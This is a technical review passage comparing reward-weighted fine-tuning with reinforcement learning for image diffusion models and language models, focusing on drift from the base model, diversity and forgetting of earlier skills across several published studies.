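The settings alone could account for much of the gap in reward. The KL-O coefficient was 2, and with unlimited images KL-O has nearly the same target as reward weighting with 2 added to every reward. If the base model's images for a prompt have a mean score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, with no score below −2, the target's mean reward is only 1/2.2, or 0.45, higher than the base model's, and the target is less than 0.2 nats from the base model. A single round of reward weighting would probably not go much further.

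Reinforcement learning had much more freedom to move away from the base. Its objective multiplied the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01, which is equivalent to β = 0.001. At that setting, 1,000 nats of per-step divergence cancel one point of reward. The comparison was therefore between one round of fine-tuning with fairly even weights and 2,000 rounds of reinforcement learning with a light penalty. Fixed samples also aren't needed to explain why KL-O reduced the reward, since a stronger pull towards the base lowers the target's reward even with unlimited images.

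The poor image quality is harder to explain this way, because images from a target so close to the base should look much like the base's own. The fixed sample is a more likely cause. Training took 8,000 steps with 128 images each, so it went through the 20,000 images about 51 times. *DPOK*'s explanation seems more convincing for the quality of the images than for their reward.

The experiments also don't compare the methods at the same distance from the base, so they can't show which one gets more reward for a given amount of drift. They used a single reward model, and training on one prompt is an unusual way to adapt a general image generator. *DPOK* also trained on larger sets of prompts, but only with reinforcement learning. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 prompts from MS-COCO, and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts from DrawBench. Aesthetic scores rose slightly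 in both cases.

Those larger runs included a network that predicts the reward from a partly denoised image, which makes the policy gradient less noisy. For the dog on the moon, adding this network raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51. If one implementation choice can change the score this much, a comparison between two implementations is weak evidence about the methods in general.

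A fairer test of the explanation would keep the weighted loss and apply the penalty to fresh images. Fan, Shen and colleagues came close to this in their work on flow models, described earlier, where a Wasserstein penalty on the current model's images raised both the reward and the diversity of online reward weighting. A weighted loss therefore does not always bring the trade-off seen in *DPOK*.

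### Positive weights on fresh images

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, written at about the same time as *DPOK*, compared reward weighting with a policy-gradient method called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). It tested two forms of reward weighting, exponential weights and a pass-or-fail threshold. Both methods generated new images during training, and neither had a KL penalty.

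The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on three rewards. Two were based on the image's file size after JPEG compression, one favouring small files and the other large ones, and used the names of 398 kinds of animal as prompts. The third was a predicted aesthetic score, with 45 common animals as prompts. DDPO reached higher rewards than either form of reward weighting on all three tasks for the same number of scored images. The two forms of weighting did about equally well, so the simpler one, the threshold, was preferable.

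These results provide little evidence about drift. DDPO made files smaller by removing backgrounds and smoothing the rest, and made them larger by adding fine noise. With such rewards, the highest-scoring method may simply be the one that damaged the pictures most. The paper deliberately left over-optimisation for later work.

DDPO also improved some prompts that reward weighting could not have improved by training on them alone. For example, the original model never succeeded in drawing a dolphin riding a bike. Training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because there were no successes to reward, but training on other animals and activities improved it. Weighted likelihood training can produce this kind of transfer too, since its network shares parameters among prompts.

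The policy gradient still did better in a more recent comparison by Yang and colleagues, at least when both methods used LoRA. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 to raise HPS-v2, a score that predicts human preferences, and counted how often each fine-tuned model's image beat the original model's on that score. They also tried a small side network that adjusts the output of the unchanged generator.

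| Trained parameters | Reward weighting | PPO with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 61% | 90% |
| Side network | 68% | 70% |
| LoRA and side network, trained together | 66% | 94% |
| LoRA and side network, trained separately | 71% | 93% |

With only the side network, the two methods were almost equal. How far a model can improve therefore depends on more than the loss, and a stronger optimiser may gain little when the network is restricted.

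The LoRA models had mixed results on scores not used in training. PPO lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 0.275 to 0.264, while reward weighting lowered it only to 0.270. But PPO raised the aesthetic score and PickScore, another measure of human preference, while reward weighting slightly lowered both. Reward weighting also had a smaller gain on HPS-v2 than PPO.

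The weights in this experiment were extremely uneven. Yang and colleagues derive a different weighting formula for each way of measuring divergence from the base. KL gives exponential weights, and a related family called α-divergences gives powers of the reward. They used a power, and with their settings the weight is

(1 + r − b)²⁰⁰⁰,

where b is the mean reward of the first training batch. An image that scores 0.001 above b gets about 7 times the weight of one that scores exactly b, and an image that scores 0.01 above it gets about 440 million times the weight. Unless nearly all the scores in a batch are extremely close together, a few of its 64 images supply almost the whole gradient. Their theory also allows a separate b for each prompt, but the experiment used the same value for all of them, so prompts that tend to score higher could dominate. Even so, less extreme settings did worse.

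They also found that this weighting beat the raw reward weights from *DPOK* with a quarter as many images, whether the images came from the original or the current model. But the learning rate for *DPOK*'s version was about 33 times lower, which may explain some of the difference. *DPOK* used raw reward weights in its own comparison with reinforcement learning, so it may have tested a rather weak form of reward-weighted fine-tuning.

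Unexpectedly, PPO's reward did not rise when Yang and colleagues set the penalty coefficient to zero or made it too small. They didn't report divergence from the base model, so this comparison, too, was not made at equal drift.

### Negative weights and faster training

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* attributed DDPO's lead to its use of the individual denoising steps. Several newer methods ignore these steps and still train much faster than DDPO, which casts doubt on that explanation. Like reward weighting, they treat the finished image as a single action, and they use the denoising loss in place of the image's log-likelihood.

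Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, show that six such methods have essentially the same update. Each draws images from the current policy or a recent copy, adds noise, and trains the network on the result with a weight computed from the reward. In most of them, the weight is the advantage, so images that score below average for their prompt have a negative weight. For a method called RAM, which came out in 2026, the network's prediction v moves towards

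v + β · (v_base − v) + (A/α) · (v_image − v_old).

Here v_base is the base model's prediction, v_old is the prediction of a recent copy of the policy, v_image is the direction that leads to the sampled image, A is the advantage, and α scales A. The first correction pulls the policy towards its base. The second moves it towards images that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

When the samples are fixed, a likelihood loss with negative weights has no minimum. Drawing fresh samples reduces this problem, and adding a penalty can remove it. AdvantageFlow, another of the six methods, adds a pull towards the base or the recent copy that is strong enough to keep the total coefficient of the squared errors positive. Suppose an image has a weight of −0.5 and the pull towards the recent copy has a weight of 1.1. The loss is then lowest when the prediction has moved away from the image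 by 0.83 times its original distance. Without the pull, the loss would keep falling as the prediction moved further away.

Passaro and colleagues compared six methods on GenEval, an automatic test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Their base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, scored 0.63. For comparison, *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), which introduced one of the six methods (AWM), lists scores of 0.67 for DALL-E 3 and 0.84 for GPT-4o.

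Each run stopped when it first reached a reward of 0.95, so that drift and diversity could be compared at the same reward. Drift is the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between 64 images from the fine-tuned model and 64 from the base model, measured for each prompt. Diversity is the average perceptual difference between images for the same prompt. The base model's diversity was 0.302.

| Method | Type of loss | Training speed | FID from the base | Diversity |
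|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Policy gradient | 1 | 114 | 0.155 |
| AWM | Weighted | 8 | 159 | 0.095 |
| DiffusionNFT | Weighted | 24 | 144 | 0.109 |
| RAM, β = 1 | Weighted | 52 | 133 | 0.163 |
| RAM, β = 2 | Weighted | 57 | 117 | 0.170 |
| RAM, β = 3 | Weighted | 44 | 113 | 0.184 |

RAM with β = 3 reached the threshold 44 times as fast as the policy-gradient method, with about the same drift and more diversity. On this task, a weighted loss therefore matches a policy gradient and costs far less. The result doesn't extend to all weighted losses, since AWM and DiffusionNFT drifted further and lost more diversity than Flow-GRPO. (The results for these three are from single models, while those for RAM are averages over three runs.)

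Different anchors may explain some of this. DiffusionNFT ties the policy mainly to a recent copy of itself, as did AWM in its main experiments, whereas RAM ties it to the original model. A recent copy limits how far each update moves the policy but does little to prevent drift over many updates, because the copy moves too.

Reward weighting closed the gap by combining fresh images, negative weights and an explicit pull towards the base. These results don't support the older form, which uses only positive weights and often a fixed set of images. None of the comparisons tests the three changes separately, but DDPO's lead over repeated reward weighting suggests that fresh images alone were not enough.

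### Regularising the finished images

Even the best version of RAM in the table lost 39% of the base model's diversity. Raising β helped, but at β = 4 the runs no longer reliably reached 0.95.

Passaro and colleagues keep this per-step penalty but add a term that depends on the finished images. In its main form, each image gets a bonus equal to

(average distance to the policy's other images) − (average distance to the base model's images).

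The first part rewards an image for differing from those the policy already produces for the same prompt, and the second penalises it for differing from those the base produces for that prompt. The distance between two images is a power of the Euclidean distance between the compressed representations in which the generator works, so no other network is needed. Eight images per prompt are enough to represent the base.

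In the earlier example, a model draws dogs facing left or right. Let the distance be 1 between dogs facing opposite ways and 0 between dogs facing the same way. If the base draws each half the time and the policy draws 90% facing left, a left-facing dog gets a bonus of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and a right-facing one gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Training then favours the rarer direction, and the bonus becomes zero for both once the split is even again. But if the policy has stopped drawing right-facing dogs, no image gets the positive bonus. Every left-facing dog gets the same −0.5, and subtracting the average cancels it. The term can therefore slow a loss of diversity but can't restore something the policy no longer produces.

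In theory, the best policy still has the form π0 · exp(reward/β)/Z, but the reward now includes the bonus, which depends on the policy itself. Training recalculates the bonus from each new group of images and adds it to the advantage.

Two other versions use different bonuses. One penalises the Fréchet distance from the base, and the other rewards only perceptual differences between the policy's own images. All three versions started from RAM. On the table's second task, drawing legible text, the base model scored 0.59 and had a diversity of 0.258. For each threshold, the RAM rows show the setting that reached it with the least drift.

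| Method | GenEval 0.96: FID | GenEval 0.96: diversity | Text 0.96: FID | Text 0.96: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, per-step penalty only | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| With the main bonus | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| With the Fréchet bonus | 112 | 0.193 | 121 | 0.213 |
| With the differences-only bonus | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

Combining the per-step penalty with a term on the finished images gave the best results. The differences-only bonus preserved the most diversity, but on the text task it left FID almost unchanged. The other two bonuses reduced drift more because they also pull the images towards the base model's. A developer therefore has to choose between more varied outputs and outputs closer to the base model's.

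These bonuses added only 3–9% to the time per training step, though the runs usually needed more steps. The advantage was smaller at the lower GenEval threshold of 0.95, where RAM with β = 3 had an FID of 113 and the main bonus had 111, a difference well within the variation between runs. The FID values are useful only for comparison, because two sets of 64 images from the same model would also be some distance apart, and the results don't include that baseline. The Fréchet version also has an advantage on FID because it trained on a similar measure.

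Passaro and colleagues tested one base model on two tasks, using automatic scores and no human raters. Two other scores, ImageReward and PickScore, were similar with and without the bonuses, which suggests that the extra variety did not come from worse pictures.

They also acknowledge that pulling a model towards its base preserves the base's biases. *DPOK* gives an example where this would be unwelcome. For the prompt "Four roses", the original Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey-related pictures because Four Roses is also a whiskey brand. Reinforcement learning made it draw flowers and raised the ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.12. A bonus for resembling the base model's images would have favoured the whiskey-related pictures.

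## Comparisons on language models

Researchers can measure forgetting directly by rerunning old benchmarks after training a language model on a new task. Two studies from 2025 did this for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and both also tested a form of filtering. Training on filtered samples freshly drawn from the current policy caused almost as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. Training on a single filtered batch from the initial model caused far more, even though the ideal target of that training is close to the base model.

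### Training on another model's answers

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. For the language models they used GRPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

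For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. With either method, the balance between old and new skills can depend on the learning rate and other settings, so they trained dozens of models with each and compared the best old-task performance at each level of new-task performance. Old-task performance barely changed as the new task improved with reinforcement learning, but it fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was sharpest for maths, where even small gains came with substantial losses on old tasks. Supervised fine-tuning of models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry showed the same trade-off, although the larger models started with higher scores.

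Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning did. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, using a similarity score that is 1 when nothing has changed. At similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

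To find out whether GRPO's fresh samples or its use of failures made the difference, they tested all four combinations on the chemistry questions.

| Source of the outputs | Correct outputs only | Correct and incorrect outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce, which is filtering with new samples drawn at every step, had nearly the same trade-off between new and old skills as GRPO and a similarly small divergence from the base model. SimPO, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so negative examples were neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent forgetting.

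The four combinations don't include the form of reward weighting that needs the least compute, in which a developer samples once from the base model and trains on the samples that pass.

### Filtering the initial model's own samples

*Retaining by Doing* tests this method under the name Self-SFT. The initial model answers each prompt five times, then trains for two passes over all the correct responses. The paper compares this with training on correct responses from a much larger teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, and with GRPO using a KL coefficient of 0.05.

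The experiments used instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each learned one of three tasks from 10,000 to 13,000 prompts: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on the other two tasks, on a set of harder maths problems, and on two safety tests.

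The table gives results for the larger models, in percentage points. A negative fall is an improvement.

| Model and method | IFEval: gain / fall elsewhere | MMLU: gain / fall elsewhere | Countdown: gain / fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, teacher's responses | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
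| Qwen 7B, teacher's responses | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE here uses no advantage estimate and the rewards are 0 or 1, so only correct samples contribute to its gradient. It too therefore amounts to training on filtered fresh samples. It caused little forgetting except on IFEval, where it caused clearly more than GRPO. But it often learned less, most obviously when Llama trained on Countdown.

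Training on the teacher's responses made Llama 8B much worse at ordinary conversation. Before training, it won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a chat benchmark. It won none after supervised training on Countdown and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same task.

For the smaller models, *Retaining by Doing* also reports KL(π0‖π), estimated from 100 examples of the new task. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy on other tasks, followed by the KL divergence in nats.

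| Model and new task | Self-SFT | Teacher's responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

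Across the six rows, accuracy on other tasks fell by an average of about 17 points with Self-SFT, 21 with the teacher's responses and half a point with GRPO. In three of the six rows, training on the model's own filtered samples lowered this accuracy more than training on the teacher's responses. Training on samples from the base model is therefore not enough to keep the policy near it.

Iterative-SFT uses the same loss and filter as Self-SFT but draws new responses from the current policy at the start of each epoch. *Retaining by Doing* trained the two Qwen models this way on IFEval and MMLU, adding rounds until accuracy on the new task matched that of the models trained on the teacher's responses. Iterative-SFT caused little or no forgetting, despite the extra rounds. In a related test, supervised fine-tuning on the responses GRPO generated during its run caused only slightly more forgetting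 than GRPO did. Neither method requires a new loss function, so a developer who already filters samples could get most of the benefit by sampling more often.

### Why the nearby target did not protect the model

An exact fit to the filtered samples would remove failures and leave the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. If training had done only that, but the policy still failed once in a million attempts on every prompt, every output would keep at least a millionth of its base probability. KL(π0‖π) would then be at most log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Self-SFT exceeded this bound in five of the six rows and reached 800 to 900 nats on Countdown. The trained models had almost certainly moved far from their targets and changed how they wrote, including how they worded correct answers.

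The experiments don't establish why, but one likely cause is the small number of responses. With at most five per prompt, the loss is lowest when the policy reproduces those particular wordings, as the section on fixed samples explained. Two passes are too few to memorise long responses, but they may be enough to shift the shared parameters towards reproducing them. That could also change the policy's responses to other prompts, which the limits on the target's distance don't cover.

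Another possible cause would grow during training. When the loss raises a token's probability π, the push on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − π, so a token with a probability of 0.2 gets eight times the push of one with a probability of 0.9. Fresh samples consist mostly of tokens that are probable under the current policy, but a fixed response can contain tokens that have become improbable as the policy changed, and these produce large updates. With unlimited samples, such updates would pull the policy back to its target, but with only five responses they pull it towards those five texts.

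Iterative-SFT could help because each round's responses come from a more recent model, or because each round adds more responses. Drawing a new batch from the initial model each epoch would separate the two explanations, but *Retaining by Doing* doesn't include that test.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that correct demonstrations can cause forgetting in a simple linear model. Each answer has several equally correct wordings, such as "4" and "four", and the teacher providing the demonstrations prefers some of them. Under certain conditions, learning this preference makes the model give wrong answers on a task it had already mastered. Exact policy-gradient training rewards every correct wording equally, so a model that starts with no preference among them never acquires one.

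In their formula, the average drift is proportional to how far the teacher's probability for a wording is from an even split. If the initial model has no preferences, its filtered samples have none on average either, so any drift should come from chance imbalances in a finite sample and disappear with unlimited data. This fits the small-sample explanation, though a linear model with fixed representations of its prompts is very different from a language model.

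### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In their toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues tried many predictors of forgetting, and KL(π0‖π) was the best, with an R² of 0.96. Total variation, another distance between output distributions, had an R² of 0.80. The R² was between 0.34 and 0.58 for measures of parameter change, and between 0.52 and 0.55 for measures of activation change. Networks trained on two different sets of arbitrary labels had different trade-offs between the tasks, but their forgetting followed the same curve when plotted against KL.

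The toy problem also supports the idea that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm. Supervised training on the closest correct distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When supervised training instead used the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning, the result matched that network on both tasks.

The relationship is weaker for language models. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 across the 18 runs in the table above. This corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line, while Shenfeld and colleagues found an R² of 0.71 with a curve. The correlation is low partly because the scale of the divergence varies so much between tasks. Using the logarithm of KL raises it to 0.62.

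Differences of scale don't explain everything, however. GRPO moved Llama 70.6 nats on Countdown with no forgetting, while Self-SFT moved Qwen only 3.0 nats on MMLU but reduced accuracy elsewhere by 14 points. Even on the same task, larger divergence accompanied more forgetting in only two of the six comparisons between Self-SFT and training on the teacher's responses. In all six, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. KL on the new task can therefore help when choosing between very different runs, but no KL threshold guarantees that a model won't forget.

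Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism by which a shift on new prompts harms old abilities. In their toy problem, updates that changed the new-task distribution more also tended to point in a direction that raised the loss on the old task. This links the shift to the harm in one small network, but it doesn't explain how strong the link should be elsewhere.

### A model with one peak or two

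*Retaining by Doing* uses distributions over a single number to explain the finding that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. One might expect the opposite, because supervised fine-tuning penalises a policy for failing to cover its data.

The desired distribution has a large peak near −3, which represents old knowledge, and a smaller one near 3.5, which represents the new task. In the first experiment, the policy starts with a single peak over the old knowledge. Forgetting is how much the policy's overlap with the old peak has fallen by the time its overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9. The overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under the supervised objective and by 0.70 under the reinforcement learning objective, so supervised training forgot slightly less.

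The ranking reverses when the policy starts with a second, smaller peak near 0.5. The reinforcement learning objective moves that peak to the new task and leaves the old one largely unchanged. The supervised objective also takes probability from the old peak, and the overlap there falls by 0.12. *Retaining by Doing* argues that two peaks are the better analogy for a language model, because such a model can already do many things.

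The supervised run in the second comparison used a learning rate 15 times as high as the reinforcement learning run, so the two are not quite comparable. At the lower rate, supervised training failed to learn the new task within 1,000 steps. When the new task was further from the policy's second peak, reinforcement learning caused forgetting too.

This example illustrates training on a teacher's answers better than it illustrates reward weighting, because the supervised data all came from the new peak, while reward-weighted samples come from peaks the base model already has. So it doesn't explain why Self-SFT caused so much forgetting.

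### Selective updates, a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but gave a different reason. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%.

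Models trained with GRPO also learned less on some tasks. On pathology images, they reached 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for supervised fine-tuning. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss or the data source. ReMax, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a sampled response with the model's most likely one, preserved MMLU-Pro performance less well than GRPO, lowering the score to 35.4%.

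Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to selective updates. If all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, their advantages are zero and GRPO does not update the parameters. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the reference answer however well the model is doing. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they describe this explanation as empirically motivated and not formally proven.

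Shenfeld and colleagues and *Retaining by Doing* both replied to earlier versions of the argument, which gave more weight to negative examples or to the advantage estimate, but their evidence is also relevant to the revised version. REINFORCE without an advantage still updates the model when every response is correct, and it caused little forgetting in most tests. Self-SFT caused a lot of forgetting, even though it is selective in one respect, since it gets no training data from prompts where every response fails. Selective updates may still help a little, because REINFORCE did worse than GRPO on instruction following.

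Another result from Lai and colleagues is hard to reconcile with their explanation. They removed the prompts that the model never answered correctly before training. This roughly halved the data, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If training on these prompts were a major cause of forgetting, removing them should have reduced it, although some of them might have become useful later in the run.

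### What the KL penalty adds

Shenfeld and colleagues got their results without any KL penalty. *Retaining by Doing* found that removing the penalty from GRPO had little effect on new-task gains or forgetting, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. In these text-only tests, fresh samples accounted for most of the reduction in forgetting. The reward-weighted loss did not prevent forgetting by itself, and an explicit penalty on the training prompts added little.

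The penalty helped the image-and-text model of Lai and colleagues more. Without it, average accuracy on the seven training tasks barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.5%, but later stages became unstable and they had to restart training several times. On a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, accuracy with written reasoning fell to 74.2%, compared with 88.5% with the penalty and 86.6% before training.

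Kumar and colleagues found mixed results when they trained two further image-and-text models on questions from medical books. The KL penalty reduced the largest relative fall in any benchmark score from 56.6% to 25.6% for InternVL3.5-1B, but increased it from 13.4% to 52.7% for Gemma 4 E2B. These are single runs with the same learning rate for all the reinforcement learning methods, so the second result may be partly chance.

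Kumar and colleagues found far less forgetting in four text-only models trained by reinforcement learning, so their results are compatible with the two 2025 studies, which mainly used text. But those studies averaged scores across several benchmarks, which can hide a sharp drop on one. According to Kumar and colleagues, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) raises the further objection that pre-training largely covers the benchmarks behind the more optimistic findings. Reinforcement learning did cause forgetting on newer and more varied tasks.

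### Learning rates and other ways to stay close

The most direct challenge to the importance of fresh samples concerns the learning rate. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. They could change whether the student or the teacher generated the training text and keep everything else the same.

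At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whoever wrote the training text. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. With the divergence that penalises missing the teacher's likely tokens, the higher rate did not improve accuracy on the new tasks, which was 71–73% at both rates. In tests of more learning rates on an arithmetic task, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison.

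*Retaining by Doing* also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting under Self-SFT. Its smaller models normally trained at 1 × 10⁻⁴, twice the higher rate in the distillation experiments. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, they forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes over the data. Distillation may have worked with smaller steps because a teacher's full set of probabilities contains more information than one sampled token and a weight. However, Piskorz and colleagues report that their main conclusions also held when they estimated the divergence from samples.

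The learning rate can't be the whole explanation. *Retaining by Doing* trained its 7- and 8-billion-parameter models at only 5 × 10⁻⁶, and training on the teacher's responses still caused severe forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate for both methods and found a better trade-off with reinforcement learning. Developers can try a lower rate before turning to repeated sampling, but they need to check that the model still learns the task.

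Some supervised methods give similar protection against forgetting without sampling from the policy throughout training. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) changes a teacher's data to resemble the model's own outputs, then trains on the changed data in the ordinary way. On chemistry problems, this led to better performance on the new task and less forgetting than an on-policy distillation method.

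Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, leave the teacher's data unchanged and weight each token by its current probability q. The weight is

q · [log(0.93/0.07) − log(q/(1 − q))],

or zero where this is negative. It is largest at a probability of about 0.57, so the model concentrates on tokens it partly knows. Tokens above 0.93 have no weight, and extremely improbable ones have almost none. On science questions, this gave a better balance between new and old skills than ordinary fine-tuning. The weights contain no reward, which is further evidence that imitation can do less damage if no token forces a large change.

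Training on a fixed batch of outputs from nearly the same model can also be fairly harmless. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests supervised fine-tuning on successful outputs from a "self-teacher", which is the model with extra information in its prompt. The fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on four tests of earlier abilities, against 41.8% with GRPO. The paper correctly treats this as worse forgetting, but the difference is far smaller than those in *Retaining by Doing*. The damage from Self-SFT therefore probably depends heavily on the task and the training settings.

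The 2025 studies scored outputs as pass or fail, so they provide no evidence about raw or exponential reward weights. Their models are also small by current standards. *Retaining by Doing* tests models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning in their 14-billion-parameter runs.

### Fresh samples and success on the new task

Earlier comparisons paid more attention to how well each method learned its task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) dates from a period when researchers were comparing PPO with advantage-weighted regression, the exponential-weight method introduced earlier for simulated robots. The paper describes a version of PPO that subtracts a KL penalty from the reward before estimating advantages, then clips the probability ratios to avoid very large updates. Both features add settings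 to tune, and avoiding them was one attraction of a weighted regression loss.

Swamy asks why reinforcement learning should have any advantage over fitting a model directly to preference data. In theory, it shouldn't if the policy and the reward model can express the same preferences and optimisation is perfect, because the reward model learns only from the preference data and sampling from the policy adds no new information about what people want.

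In practice, online and offline training gave clearly different results, even with the same loss. Swamy trained models to summarise text with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The offline version used pairs from a human preference dataset. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same dataset, and paired the best with the worst. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

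| Training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% |
| DPO on samples from the starting model | 56.1% |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on samples from the result | 59.3% |

One batch from the starting model was enough to beat the human pairs here, although it wasn't enough to prevent forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. A model can write summaries that win more often and still lose other skills. Swamy also found evidence against the idea that online training works only because it keeps the policy closer to its reference, and favoured the explanation given earlier, that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

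In *Is it RL or Data?* (October 2026), Chaudhry compares GRPO with filtering in a controlled test. Chaudhry used each method to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same prompts, which were number puzzles that a program could check exactly. For filtering, Chaudhry drew 192 samples per prompt from the base model and tried 27 combinations of settings, training set and number of passes to avoid an unfairly weak baseline. GRPO used one standard recipe with no KL penalty.

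On 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, filtering raised test accuracy from 67.3% to 69.6%, while GRPO raised it to 78.8%. Chaudhry then used only the 73 prompts that the base model sometimes solved. GRPO reached 77.8% and filtering 66.9%, a gap of 10.9 points. Three rounds of filtering with fresh samples closed 3.2 points of that gap. The rest could come from GRPO's use of failed attempts or from its much more frequent sampling, with 300 new batches.

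Filtering worked especially poorly on the hard problems. Hard prompts made up 34 of the 100 in the mixed set, but only 595 of the 7,961 samples that passed the filter came from them, which is the imbalance towards easy prompts derived earlier. On hard test problems, the filtered models scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, no real improvement on the base model's 29.0%, while the GRPO models scored between 40.7% and 58.0%.

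Chaudhry didn't measure forgetting, but the result affects how to read experiments that do. A filtered model may stay near the base simply because it has hardly learned its task, so these experiments need to compare methods at the same level of success on the new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues did.

Training on fresh samples can also cause losses within the task itself, because a solution the policy stops producing no longer appears in new batches. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a model trained with GRPO could lose the ability to answer some prompts in the area it was training on. Replaying successful outputs from earlier in the run helped the model keep solving more problems when it had 64 or 128 attempts. Those outputs are filtered samples from older policies, so mixing some of them with fresh samples may work better than always discarding the old batch.
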